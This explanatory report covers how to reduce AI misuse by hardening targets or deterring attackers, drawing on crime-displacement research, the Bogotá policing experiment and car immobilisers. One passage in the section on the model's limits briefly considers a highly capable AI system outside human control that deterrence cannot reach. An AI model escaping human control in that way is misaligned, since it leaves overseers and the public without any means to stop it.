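# Hardening targets or deterring attackers: how to defend against AI misuse

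## Hardening, deterrence and how an attacker chooses

AI misuse is the use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or getting help with making a dangerous virus. A government can spend money to reduce it in two ways. It can pay for checks on orders of synthetic DNA (genetic material that companies make to a customer's design) and for programmers to fix flaws in widely used software. Or it can pay investigators to trace the people who misuse AI, and prosecutors to put them in prison. Economists and criminologists have studied the same choice for ordinary crime since the 1960s, and much of the evidence comes from burglars, car thieves and robbers.

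Some experts on AI security put deterrence ahead of technical protection. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists what mattered most. The group ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, and secure hardware for AI models fourth and eighth. That strategy addresses only hostile governments, which are one part of the problem. When the group judged value for money, it ranked a shared library of security tools first.

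### What the words mean

Hardening means making an attack harder, more expensive or less likely to succeed. Examples include door locks, software fixes and checks on DNA orders. Criminologists call this "target hardening". In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1995) treats it as the simplest of many techniques for reducing opportunities for a particular crime.

A defender hardens the attack surface. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The idea also applies to supply chains and whole societies. For example, every company that sells synthetic DNA is part of the surface, and one seller that doesn't check its buyers leaves a gap however careful the others are.

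Deterrence discourages attackers with the prospect of being identified and punished. It depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, and AI can make that harder. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

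Resilience is the capacity to limit the harm of a successful attack and recover from it. For example, a hospital with good backups can have its computers working again two days after an attack disables them.

Hardening and deterrence overlap because a visible lock stops some of the thieves who try it and persuades others not to try. CNAS (2018), an American defence think tank, calls the second effect deterrence through denial, in which the opponent thinks an attack so unlikely to succeed that it is not worth the attempt. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of securing a car, and adds that thieves may then turn to easier targets. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* points out that deterrence by denial takes many forms and overlaps with deterrence by punishment. For example, a thief who needs ten minutes to open a lock instead of one also risks being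 seen by a passing police officer for nine more minutes. Here, "deterrence" on its own means the prospect of punishment, and "deterrence by denial" means the effect of hardening on the attacker's decision.

### How an attacker decides

The standard model comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first came out in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. On this view criminals need no special motives. Their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and that is enough. A simple version of the rule is that a person attacks if

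p·B − c − q·S > u

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the gain if it does, and c is the money, time and effort it takes to try. The certainty of punishment, q, is the chance that the attacker is punished, and S is the severity of that punishment. The value of the attacker's best alternative is u, and that alternative may be an honest job, a different crime or doing nothing.

Becker used different letters, with p for the chance of conviction. He also worked with utility instead of plain sums, so a gambler and a cautious person could choose differently when facing the same odds. The version above ignores attitudes to risk, which makes it cruder but easier to calculate with.

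Suppose a ransomware gang can attack a hospital, attack a clinic, or do ordinary programming work worth 12. Ransomware is a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars. For the hospital, p is 0.5, B is 100, c is 10, q is 0.05 and S is 200, so the attack is worth 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. The clinic would pay a ransom of only 80 but is otherwise the same, so attacking it is worth 20. That makes the clinic the best alternative to the hospital, and the gang attacks the hospital because 30 is more than 20.

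| Measure | Term that changes | Value of hospital attack | Value of clinic attack | What the gang does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 | 20 | Attacks the hospital |
| Hospital fixes its software | p falls to 0.3 at the hospital | 10 | 20 | Moves to the clinic |
| Hospital adds login checks that take longer to get past | c rises to 30 at the hospital | 10 | 20 | Moves to the clinic |
| Hospital keeps good backups and would pay less | B falls to 60 at the hospital | 10 | 20 | Moves to the clinic |
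| Both fix their software | p falls to 0.3 at both | 10 | 4 | Takes the job |
| Police catch three times as many gangs | q rises to 0.15 for both | 10 | 0 | Takes the job |
| Courts triple the sentence | S rises to 600 for both | 10 | 0 | Takes the job |

Every measure in the table cuts the value of attacking the hospital from 30 to 10. The gang's next move depends on u. If the clinic is still open to attack, the gang attacks it instead. If the gang's best remaining option is a job, it stops. Punishment has an advantage here because the gang risks arrest whichever target it attacks, while the hospital's software fix protects only the hospital. But a fix that the software's maker sends to every customer applies just as widely. If the job were worth 5 instead of 12, the gang would attack the hospital in all of the last three rows. Better legal jobs are another way to reduce crime, as Becker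 noted.

The last two rows have the same result, although Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity.

AI has the opposite effect, raising p and lowering c. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and split the risk in each into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, and all four factors contributed to the increase. A panel of nine experts supplied the estimates for one model, and language models simulating experts supplied them for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The direction of the change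 is consistent with the formula, since more people find an attack worthwhile when p rises and c falls.

### Where blocked attacks go

Displacement occurs when a blocked attack reappears elsewhere or in another form. Whether it happens depends on how good the attacker's alternatives are. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, coined the phrase "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of each kind of crime. Two crimes that look alike to the police may have quite different properties for an offender.

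In Germany, for example, a law required motorcyclists to wear helmets, and from 1980 those who did not faced fines, so a thief who rode off bareheaded stood out. Motorcycle thefts fell, while car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts also fell. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that neither cars nor bicycles gave the same thrill, that cars were generally harder to steal, and that a bicycle does not take a person as far, which in the formula means that u was low.

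Displacement is far from inevitable, as Hesseling, in *Displacement*, concluded from a review of 55 studies, but it can take six forms. Most of these examples come from that review:

- Place: when New York police sent narcotics teams into drug-dealing neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, dealers moved from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings.
- Time: after a campaign in Plymouth, England, to get drivers to lock their cars, some car crime shifted to the early hours of the morning.
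- Target: when England required steering locks on new cars from 1971, thefts of new cars fell and the risk to older cars almost doubled.
- Method: when London post offices put up screens between cashiers and customers, some robbers took to making threats with guns at the screen.
- Type of crime: after one public housing estate fitted security devices to its ground floors, thefts of vehicles on the estate rose.
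- Offender: police arrest a drug dealer, and someone new takes over the corner.

*Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, counts the last of these as replacement rather than displacement, because the original offender has not adapted to anything. It still belongs in the list because the neighbours are no better off and because arrests, unlike locks, can cause it. Several forms can occur together, as when a burglar goes to a new district at a new hour with new tools.

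Offenders tend to make whichever change is easiest for them, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* advises police to work out that change in advance and either block it too or at least watch for it.

Displacement is benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more. The post office screens show how hard the two can be to tell apart. Robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, but failed attempts went up, many of them with guns. This looks benign because far fewer robbers got any money, but it may not have been benign for the cashiers who faced guns through the screens.

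A measure can also reduce crime against targets it did not protect, an effect Clarke and Weisburd call diffusion of benefits. They describe two causes. One is that offenders overestimate their chance of being caught. The University of Surrey put cameras over three of its four car parks, and thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents in the year before to 65 in the year after. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that they fell just as much in the car park without cameras, probably because would-be thieves had heard of the cameras and did not know what they covered. The other cause is that offenders decide the effort is no longer worthwhile. On a British housing estate where many burglars were after the cash in coin-operated gas and electricity meters, the meters were removed only from homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the whole estate, since burglars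 could no longer count on finding a meter in any given home.

Defenders need to know a measure's net effect, which is the harm prevented where the measure applies, minus the harm displaced elsewhere, plus any harm also prevented there. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one district but displaces 50 similar ones to the next, its net effect is 50 crimes prevented.

### Who the attackers are

The terms of the formula vary considerably between attackers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts attackers of computer systems into criminal groups, state-sponsored groups, hacking activists, insiders, and automated attackers, whose motive is their operator's. Four types of attacker are enough to show most of the model's implications.

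An opportunistic attacker attacks because the attack is easy, and often gives up when it is not. B is small for this attacker, so a small rise in c is enough to prevent the attack, and the best alternative may be to do nothing. Much of the success in the Surrey car parks probably came from opportunists giving up.

Organised criminals want money and know several ways of getting it. Their u is high and consists largely of other crimes, so they quickly abandon a hardened target and offend elsewhere. *AI Integrity* (2026), on attackers who plant hidden behaviour in AI models, leaves profit-seeking gangs off its list of main suspects because such tampering earns little compared with ransomware or stealing the model itself. Organised offenders also adapt well. Hesseling cites a study of two streets in Amsterdam where drug dealers swapped information by radio to identify undercover officers, then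 changed their hours and locations accordingly.

For an ideological attacker, B is a political or religious aim. Often only one target will serve it, so u is low. Such attackers are less likely to switch to something else when a defender blocks them, but also less likely to give up, because even a hard attack on the right target is better for them than any alternative. S varies among these attackers. *AI Integrity* notes that domestic terrorists face prosecution, while terrorist organisations face retaliation that could destroy them, so an organisation may fear a response that its individual members would accept.

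States have money and time, which makes c almost irrelevant. Their hackers seldom stand trial, so S is mostly a matter of sanctions, exposure or retaliation against the government. For a state hacker with no fear of punishment, the hospital in the table above is worth 20 instead of 10, even with its software fixed. Tripling q changes nothing, because the expected punishment is still zero. Capable actors are states, organised groups or skilled individuals with the means and motive to look for another route, and states are the clearest example. Murray and colleagues use a five-step scale of attackers, from amateurs at the bottom to top-priority operations by the best-equipped institutions, and evidence from car thieves and vandals is most relevant to the bottom of that scale.

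### Where the model gives out

Some attackers do not mind being punished. For one who expects to die, or who wants a trial for the publicity, S is close to zero or even counts as part of the gain, and spending on detectives prevents the attack only if they catch the attacker beforehand. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar point about a highly capable AI system outside human control. Deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs the consequences and changes course to avoid punishment. Such a system may do none of these things, so defenders would have to rely on hardening and resilience.

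The other problem is that attackers do not know p or q. Becker said that the theory does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and in practice offenders rely on rough guesses. Clarke and Weisburd describe a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England, with working cameras on two, dummies on three and nothing on the other 75. After some well-publicised arrests and a tour of local schools by one of the camera buses, vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The children did not know which buses had cameras.

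Attackers' guesses can also improve with time. In April 1965 New York raised its transit police from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 and had them patrol the subway from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies dropped at once, both day and night. After about eight months they began to rise again, much faster in the daytime, as you would expect if robbers had gradually learned the patrol hours.

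## Does preventing crime in one place move it elsewhere?

Until the 1970s most criminologists would have said yes, because they attributed crime to poverty, neglect and bad company and gave little weight to opportunities such as an unlocked door. Edwin Sutherland, often described as the father of criminology, wrote in a 1947 textbook that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way in which a situation affects crime. On this view a town has a more or less fixed amount of crime, and a lock only changes which house the burglar picks. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view, since blocked crime is supposed to flow elsewhere like water. If it were true, hardening targets would always have close to zero net effect on crime.

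In 1976 Clarke and three colleagues at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published a report that gave opportunity a much larger role in explaining crime. Clarke recalled in 2012 that the first reviewer compared the idea to "playing with one's toes" and predicted that it would not catch on. The report's evidence was mixed, and the four did not yet dare to call opportunity a cause of crime.

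A finding about suicide did the most to change the argument. Household gas in Britain used to contain poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed it, first by changing how they made the gas, to save money, and then by switching to natural gas from the North Sea. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

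Those figures imply that deaths from gas fell by nearly 2,300 a year and that deaths by all other means rose by about 260. Even if the whole rise was displacement, it offset only about one-ninth of the fall in gas deaths.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by other means had generally increased between 1960 and 1971, markedly in some groups. The change of gas also seemed to have less effect in Scotland and the Netherlands. In a follow-up paper, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that other forms of suicide happened to be rising there at the same time and hid the fall. They may well be right, but a coincidental rise looks just like displacement in national statistics. The fall in England and Wales was too big for this ambiguity to matter much.

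Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing one opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should prevent crime too. The argument is weaker for theft, because a thief who needs money today will need it again tomorrow, whereas a suicidal person's despair may pass within a week, in which case the change in the gas has saved a life for good. The gas case therefore refutes the strict hydraulic view, but we can't use it to estimate how much theft or burglary moves elsewhere.

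### What the reviews counted

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. Many evaluations checked for more than one side effect, such as a rise in burglary in the next district and a rise in car theft in the original one, so the review had 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell beyond the measure's target, in 27%.

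Two reviewers independently judged every observation, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns readers to interpret the percentages cautiously. The reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is weaker than showing that offenders had moved. Many of the original studies had weak designs, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data.

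Only 13 of the 102 studies had good enough data to estimate the size of the side effects. In those studies, any displacement was partial, and diffusion was slightly more common than displacement. This result is more useful to a defender, who needs to know how much crime moved as well as whether any did.

Later reviews of other measures reached similar results. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, reviewed police operations, such as patrols and crackdowns, that targeted particular places. Sixteen evaluations had usable figures, and diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. 3ie, an organisation that appraises research reviews, gives this review a "low" confidence rating. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, examined larger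 areas, because a study of only a few streets misses crime that moves elsewhere in the district. They found 43 studies and could combine 20 of them statistically. Crime fell significantly where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

By 2014, Johnson, Guerette and Bowers had concluded that preventing crime in one place probably does not simply move it nearby. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, accept that conclusion but point out that the research behind it mostly covers small projects and the streets next to them.

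The most striking thing in the Guerette and Bowers data is how the results differ between forms of displacement. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, gives a breakdown of 572 of the observations:

| What might change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
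| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion is more common than displacement only in the first row. In the other four rows combined, displacement appears in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. The often-repeated finding that the two are equally common therefore depends on studies of place, which make up nearly half of the total. The numbers in the lower rows are small (36% of 31 is only 11 cases), but the overall average is still weak reassurance about attackers who change their target or method.

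### Why the counts disagree

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reached figures that look quite different when it reviewed studies published up to March 2021 on measures meant to deter offenders. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found it.

Most of the gap comes from what each review counted. CREST counted studies, so a study that looked for displacement in six ways and found it in one counts as a study with displacement. Guerette and Bowers would have recorded the same study as one observation of displacement out of six. Clarke also gives Guerette and Bowers's results by study. Of the 102 studies, 68 found no displacement and 39 found diffusion. All the observations of displacement therefore came from the other third of the studies, which averaged more than four each.

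The two reviews also covered different measures. Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police tactics, while CREST included patrols. CREST found that crime moved to another place in 28 studies, half of which involved surveillance, mostly police patrols. An offender can see when a patrol leaves, or walk to a street without one.

CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but its figures don't establish this. More studies found displacement (38) than diffusion (30). Diffusion has the higher percentage only because fewer than half as many studies looked for it, and researchers are probably more likely to look for it, or to report that they did, when they can already see crime falling nearby.

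### How to measure what moved

The usual tool is the weighted displacement quotient, which compares crime in three areas before and after a measure. Call the protected area T, the ring of streets around it N, and a similar area too far away to be affected F. Then

quotient = (N after ÷ F after − N before ÷ F before) ÷ (T after ÷ F after − T before ÷ F before)

Dividing by F removes whatever was happening to crime in general. Suppose a council puts better locks on every home in one district, and burglaries change like this (the numbers are invented):

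| Area | Before | After | After, if it had followed the distant area |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, new locks | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| N, surrounding ring | 300 | 290 | 270 |
| F, distant area | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Burglary in the district goes from 0.200 to 0.133 of the distant area's level, a change of −0.067. In the ring it goes from 0.300 to 0.322, a change of +0.022. The quotient is 0.022 ÷ −0.067, or about −0.33.

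The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing takes a quotient above 0 to mean that benefits spread, one between 0 and −1 to mean that some crime moved but less than the measure prevented, and one below −1 to mean that more moved than it prevented. Here the locks prevented 60 burglaries and 20 moved to the ring, for a net reduction of 40. The displacement is easy to miss in the ring's figures alone, because burglary there fell by 10 when it should have fallen by 30.

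The quotient has a serious weakness: it divides by the effect of the measure, so a small effect can produce an extreme value. If the locks had prevented only 2 burglaries, the same 20 extra burglaries in the ring would give a quotient of −10. Those 20 may also be due to chance, which typically moves a count of 300 burglaries about 17 away from its long-run average. Wheeler (2018) explains in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* that confidence intervals can't be calculated for the quotient, so there is no way to tell how much of a result is luck. Wheeler's alternative allows confidence intervals because it uses differences between the counts instead of a ratio.

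The evaluator also has to choose how wide to make the ring. A ring that is too narrow misses burglars who went further, but in one wide enough to contain 3,000 burglaries, an extra 20 can't be distinguished from normal variation.

### Why offenders stop

Bennett and Wright (1984) asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary, and 43% said they would look for another target. Some of the others took it as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. They may have tried again another day, and people do not always describe their own habits accurately. But if the hydraulic view were right, all of these active burglars would look for another target, and fewer than half said they would.

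Part of the explanation is that finding another target takes effort. A burglar who has found an empty house with a weak back door has already done some work, and if a new lock keeps him out, he has to search again for a gain that may be no larger.

Offenders also know few places well. They learn the streets around their homes, their jobs and their friends, including who is out during the day and which way to run. Eck (1993) suggested that offenders are less likely to use an opportunity the further it is from these familiar places. Interviews partly support this. Sex workers told Matthews (1990) that they had stopped after a police crackdown around a London park because the obvious alternative area was too far to be worth the trip. People involved in drug dealing and prostitution told Weisburd and colleagues (2006) that they would not move to places where other offenders were in control.

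Liverpool made burglary harder on a large scale by putting up 3,178 lockable gates across the alleys behind terraced houses, where burglars had been breaking in from the back. Clarke reports that in the first year every pound spent on gates saved £1.86 in burglary costs, with little apparent displacement and some benefit to nearby streets without gates. More burglars in the gated areas began to use front doors and other ways in, but not enough to cancel the gain.

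Not knowing how far a measure reaches can also stop offenders, and probably protected the fourth car park in Surrey. Police in Fortaleza, Brazil, use this uncertainty by blocking a street without warning for five or six hours, searching about 100 vehicles, and then setting up somewhere else on another day. Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 of these roadblocks from 2012 and 2013. Violent crime in the area fell by 35% during an average roadblock. It rose by 6% straight afterwards, but then stayed lower for the next two or three days, which cancelled the rise. Carvalho and Guerra found no sign of crime moving to blocks up to 1.5 kilometres away, and suggest that the unpredictability may have prevented this. An offender who doesn't know where the next roadblock will be cannot easily choose a safer street.

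### Where the studies did not look

Most of this evidence comes from the streets next to a project in the months after it began. Of the 572 observations in Guerette's table, only 31 are about changes in when offenders commit crimes, and only 49 are about changes in method. Short studies can also miss slow changes. The switch to front doors in Liverpool did not show up immediately, so a study that ended early would have found no sign that burglars had adapted.

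A well-known case from Buenos Aires shows why it is hard to detect crime that moves far away. After the 1994 bombing of the AMIA, a Jewish community centre, police guarded Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock, and car theft fell sharply on the guarded blocks. The data covered 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, home to 6.9% of the city's people, so thieves could have moved to areas outside the data. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that nobody observed where the thieves chose to go, which makes it hard to tell whether they stole cars elsewhere.

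Studies of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime, are also small, typically with fewer than 30 streets in each group. A study that small will almost certainly miss a few displaced crimes scattered over hundreds of surrounding streets, so a finding of no displacement is weak evidence that there was none.

### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016 Bogotá agreed to a test large enough to detect crime moving to nearby streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, selected 1,919 stretches of street with moderate to high crime and randomly assigned them to more policing, better municipal services, both or neither. Police roughly doubled their time on 756 of them, from 92 minutes a day to 169, for eight months. The city assigned 201 to services such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection, including 75 that also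 got the extra patrols. Police had crime records for all 136,984 stretches of street in the city, so the researchers could check tens of thousands of streets near the treated ones.

In Blattman and colleagues' 2019 working paper, the best estimate is that the two programmes prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets but added about 900 on streets within 250 metres. Almost all of the increase was due to the patrols. It averaged only about one extra crime for every 60 nearby streets over eight months, but there were 52,095 such streets.

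The net result was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2% of the city's total. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 583 to a rise of 1,720, so the experiment does not show that patrols increased crime. According to the published version, it does show that they did not reduce crime by more than 2%.

Property crimes rose by an estimated 990, while violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer murders and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. The difference between them is stronger evidence, because if the programmes had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive tend to move elsewhere, while a crime of passion may never happen once the moment has passed. The gas case fits this explanation too.

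Property crime probably moved, but this is only a best guess. The evidence of displacement disappeared when the researchers measured exposure by the number of treated streets nearby instead of by whether there were any. The finding that the programmes brought no large fall in crime across the city is more robust.

The one hopeful result came from the 75 streets that received both programmes. Reported crime there fell by 45.6%, according to the summary in *Micro Places*, from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy. But 75 streets is a small sample, and in the working paper the researchers advise caution because those streets happened to start with more crime than the others.

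*Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a similar experiment in Medellín, Colombia, where police gave extra patrols to 384 of 967 hot spots for six months in 2015. Blattman and colleagues report that the direct effects were again small. They found no evidence that the benefits spread, and the results were too uncertain to rule out displacement.

The Bogotá experiment does not contradict the earlier reviews of locks, lights and gates. Patrols deter thieves by making punishment more certain on one street for part of the day, so a thief can avoid them by walking for three minutes, whereas a new door stays in place. Fortaleza's police also used deterrence and apparently avoided displacement, perhaps because they kept moving, while the Bogotá police returned to the same streets for eight months. But the Bogotá experiment undermines the assumption that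 benefits usually spread. Blattman and colleagues argue that policymakers should treat the direction of these side effects as uncertain, which seems right for crimes committed for money.

### What this says about capable actors

Nearly all of these studies are about people who offend close to home, for modest gains, using skills they already have. Capable actors differ in all these respects, so 26% is not a reliable estimate of how many of their blocked attacks will move elsewhere. Nobody has measured the true share, which could be far higher.

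The reasons for stopping are all weaker for these attackers. Extra effort matters less when the gain is large. An unfamiliar method is less of an obstacle to a group that can spend three months learning it or hire someone who already knows it. These attackers can also test a defence to find out what it covers, instead of guessing as car thieves and vandals do.

Distance hardly matters to a hacker, who can switch to any other computer with the same flaw, even on another continent. The quotient can't be used here either, because there is no surrounding ring in which to count displaced attacks. An evaluator would have to track changes of target and method instead, which criminologists have studied much less than changes of place. CREST calls this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where the choice of target and tactics is so important. Researchers have tried to fill it in only a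 few cases, including aircraft hijacking, whose history is covered later.

The limited evidence on determined offenders mostly shows them adapting. Blattman and colleagues cite Dell (2015), who found that when Mexican authorities stepped up enforcement against drug trafficking, the traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities. CREST's review describes a study of the port of Rotterdam, where port employees began helping traffickers after security was tightened, by passing on information and access cards or getting them past security checks. Another study in the review found that pirates changed their tactics when ships and their surroundings became better guarded.

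None of these cases shows that all the blocked crime came back. A gang that has to recruit a port worker takes on a new expense and a new witness, and some gangs will not find a worker to recruit. Prevention can still have a positive net effect when displacement is common among capable actors, so a defender needs to know how much worse the attacker's second choice is.

Sometimes the alternative crime is bad enough that skilled criminals don't take it up. In the mid-1990s, American fraudsters cloned mobile phones, copying a phone's identity so that their calls were billed to someone else. At its peak in 1996, this cost as much as $800 million a year. Phone companies then changed their systems and eliminated the problem. Clarke, who studied the case with two colleagues, reports no evidence of a shift to the next most common fraud, signing up for a phone under a false identity. That fraud required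 forged papers instead of electronics. Cloners also couldn't look for customers with easier phones to copy, because the companies had fixed their own networks.

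## Car theft and the engine immobiliser

Unlike phone companies, which could fix a whole network at once, car makers can usually improve only the cars they have not yet built. An engine immobiliser is an electronic lock that blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. It stopped hot-wiring, which had been a popular way to steal cars. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring immobilisers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Australia followed in 2001 and Canada in 2007.

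The European rule did not cover cars already on the road. It takes about 25 years to replace nearly all of a country's cars, so for a long time thieves could choose between protected and unprotected ones.

### A natural experiment

Simply comparing car theft before and after 1998 would not reveal much about the immobiliser's effect. Theft had risen steeply in the early 1990s, partly because of the fall of the Iron Curtain, and that rise may have prompted the rule. Theft might have fallen again without the rule. Comparing owners who buy security devices with owners who don't is no better, because the buyers may be more careful or live in more dangerous places.

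The rule avoided both problems. Whether a car had an immobiliser depended on when it was built, not on how careful its owner was or how common theft was nearby. Economists call this a natural experiment, because a change in the law sorted the cars into groups much as a researcher might have.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008. For each of 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class, they calculated the share of cars stolen at each age in each year. Some manufacturers had introduced the immobiliser before the deadline. It became standard on the Volkswagen Golf in 1995 but on the Ford Escort only in 1998. These differences in timing allowed them to separate the effect of the device from the effects of a car's age, its model and the general trend in theft.

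The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% to 100% in four years, while central locking and alarms spread much more slowly. This makes it less likely that those other features caused the effect attributed to the immobiliser.

### What happened to the older cars

If thieves took 100 cars a year from a large group before immobilisers, the working paper's estimates imply that the figure fell to about 63 for cars with the device, a drop of 37%, and rose to about 130 for older cars without it. Comparing 63 with 130 would exaggerate the benefit, because part of that gap arose from thieves turning to the older cars.

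The working paper gives a net fall of about 50%. This figure comes from treating the logarithms in its regression directly as percentages, which overstates large falls. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives 40%.

That is roughly the fall to expect once every car has an immobiliser, but the benefit could have been much smaller in the meantime. The working paper's estimates imply that when half the cars on the road had the device, extra thefts of the other half would have cancelled about four-fifths of the thefts it prevented. But the figure of 130 is very imprecise, and the true one could be anywhere from 100 to about 167. Van Ours and Vollaard describe the displacement as substantial over the first ten years. It was partial, as in the reviews of smaller projects, and it shrank as owners scrapped their old cars.

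Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that car thieves switched to motorcycles, because motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995. This is a weak test, because they did not look at other crimes, and motorcycle theft might have fallen faster if cars had stayed easy to steal.

### Which thieves gave up

The immobiliser did most for the cheapest cars. These are the working paper's estimates for each class, converted from logarithms:

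| Class of car | Example | Fall in theft |
|---|---|---|
| City car | Renault Twingo | 49% |
| Economy | Opel Corsa | 53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | 29% |
| Mid-size | Volkswagen Passat | 27% |
| Executive | BMW 5-series | 15% |

Before the immobiliser became standard, thieves took executive cars about four times as often as city cars. The estimate of the device's effect on executive cars is too uncertain to rule out no effect at all, so it helped least where the risk was greatest. This is probably because different people steal different kinds of car. Police investigators described joyriders, and people with no way home after a night out, who took whatever cheap car was easy to start. Professionals wanted expensive cars to sell, so the extra trouble was worth it to them.

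A minority of thieves adapted by stealing the keys first, sometimes by breaking into the owner's home. This is malign displacement, because most people would rather lose a car from the street than have their home burgled as well. The evidence on how many thieves did this is anecdotal, but the immobiliser remained about equally effective for ten years, so most thieves can't have done it.

After about ten years, skilled thieves found an electronic way to bypass the immobiliser. The method required preparation and technical knowledge, so the immobiliser still stopped occasional thieves. The Dutch data end in 2008, about when this method appeared, so they cannot show how much it has since reduced the immobiliser's protection.

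### What it cost

The immobiliser cost no more than €50 a car. In 1995 thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year, and a car lasted about 14.5 years, so about 7.25 of every 100 cars would eventually be stolen. A 40% reduction prevents 2.9 of those thefts, or one for every 34 cars. Preventing one theft therefore cost at most about €1,700 (34 × €50).

Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates that a vehicle theft costs society between €5,000 and €12,000. Even the lowest estimate is nearly three times the cost of preventing one. That is surprisingly good for a measure that protects every car, including the great majority that thieves would never have targeted.

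Without a law, many owners might not buy an immobiliser, even though it is a bargain. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that people are bad at taking precautions against rare events, and most drivers never have a car stolen. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90% of car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

The United States did not require immobilisers, but most manufacturers fitted them anyway. They were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia's 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands', according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers.

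Before 2020 this made little difference, and insurance claims for theft were about as common for Hyundais and Kias as for other cars. Then videos, many of them from young people known as the Kia Boys, spread on social media and showed how easy the cars were to steal. Thieves in Minneapolis and St Paul took 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). In Minneapolis, the 2022 thefts were linked to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 road accidents. Across the country, theft claims for the two brands were more than 11 times as frequent in late 2023 as in early 2020.

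The cars had been just as vulnerable before the videos. In the formula, the videos raised p and lowered c for teenagers who had never stolen a car. They also raised B, because a theft now brought status among friends. AI could do the same to other old weaknesses. A flaw that only a few specialists knew how to exploit can quickly lead to mass crime when a model can explain it to anybody who asks.

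In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without a key in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared cars that had the upgrade with eligible cars without it. Theft claims were 46% lower on the upgraded cars, and claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 52% lower.

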